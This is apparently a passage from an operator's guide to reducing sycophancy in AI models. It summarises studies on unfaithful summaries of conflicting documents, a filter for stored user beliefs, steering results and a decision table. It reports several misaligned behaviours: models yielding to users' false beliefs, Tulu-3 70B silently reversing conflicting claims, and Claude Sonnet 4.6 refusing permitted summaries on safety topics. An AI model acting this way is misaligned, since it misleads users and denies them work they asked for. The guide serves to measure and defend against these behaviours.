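All 22 model versions summarised agreeable documents faithfully more often than conflicting ones, with gaps of 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, faithfully summarising about 99% of the agreeable documents and 66.7% of the conflicting ones. Larger models generally had larger gaps than smaller ones in the same family. Asking a model to reason first often widened the gap, and instructions meant to prevent the problem didn't solve it.

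The type of failure matters to an operator as much as the rate. On safety-related topics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed by refusing, which the user can see. Tulu-3 70B, an open model, was more troubling because it reversed conflicting claims with no indication to the user. It reversed 6.2% of them on those topics after supervised fine-tuning and 46.9% after the preference training that followed (direct preference optimisation).

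Zahraei and colleagues identify preference training as the main cause. In Tulu-3 70B, it raised the overall gap from 4.2 to 31.2 points. Its effect was closer to that of supervised fine-tuning in a controlled run without safety data, where supervised fine-tuning accounted for 8.7 points and preference training added 11.5.

None of this training was designed specifically to make models resist misleading users, so the study doesn't show that consistency training or Wei and colleagues' synthetic examples would have the same effect. But both teach a model to give less weight to claims in the prompt, and a user who asks for a summary wants those claims reported. A developer could add training examples in which the correct response reports a false claim and attributes it to its source. A truth probe may cause a similar problem by flagging "Sydney is the capital" in a faithful summary. The operator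 could turn the probe off for such tasks or have a second model check the flag against the user's request.

### Filtering what the model reads

An operator without access to the weights or activations can still change the prompt. Many assistants store facts about a user and add them to later prompts, so a user's mistaken belief from one conversation can mislead the model in another. For example, a stored note might say that the user thinks Sydney is Australia's capital.

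Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, tested a gate against this in October 2026. It works in three steps:

1. A separate language model labels each stored note as a belief, a preference, a fact about the user or unclear.
2. It also labels what the question needs, such as an objective answer or a personal one.
3. A fixed table uses the two labels to decide whether to keep the note, drop it or rewrite it. A rewritten belief begins with a warning that it is something the user believes, not an established fact.

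The gate uses only the question and the notes, so it works with a hosted model. The researchers tested it on four small open models. It reduced sycophancy on factual questions in all four, compared with leaving the notes unchanged. The reduction was statistically significant in 11 of 12 combinations of model and judge.

Dropping every note reduced sycophancy further, but made the assistant much less useful. Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy across the benchmark's five tasks fell from 44.0% with the gate to 13.5% with no notes, because some tasks require the model to use information about the user. Rewriting every note may work as well as the gate, since the judges often disagreed about which was better.

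Even with the gate, three of the four models followed the note at least 80% of the time when it contradicted evidence in the task. The researchers scored only 250 answers for each setting, and the model that labelled the notes was also one of the three judges.

The researchers also combined the gate with steering away from sycophancy. In Llama, this lowered the sycophancy rate from 35.8% to 31.3%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Steering produced no significant reduction in any of the 600 comparisons across all the models and settings once they corrected for the number of tests. The gate is therefore the better-supported choice, although they tested it only on stored beliefs, not on beliefs the user states in the current message, such as "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney".

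### A decision guide

The table lists suggested starting points based on what access the operator has to the model, whether they have correct answers to use as labels, and whether they know how users are likely to mislead the model. If a hosted service offers fine-tuning, the operator can also consider the fine-tuning methods listed for open weights. In every case, the operator should test with users who are right as well as users who are wrong, and include some tasks that ask the model to report a false claim faithfully.

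| Access | Labels | Cue | Where to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Yes | Known | Fine-tune on examples where the user is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Use a probe to choose answers for offline review. |
| Open weights | Yes | Unknown | Fine-tune on several kinds of cue. Fit a probe on equally varied data to look for cues the training missed. |
| Open weights | No | Known | Use consistency training, provided the model's neutral answers are reliable and users rarely need to correct it. |
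| Open weights | No | Unknown | Ask the model to judge its own answer. If it doubts the answer, ask the neutral question. |
| Hosted, text only | Yes | Known | Remove or rewrite the cue, and use the labels to check that accuracy improves. |
| Hosted, text only | No | Known | Remove or rewrite the cue, and have people review a sample where this changes the answer. |
| Hosted, text only | Either | Unknown | Ask the model to judge its answer in a new conversation. If it doubts the answer, have it restate the question without the user's opinions and answer that. |
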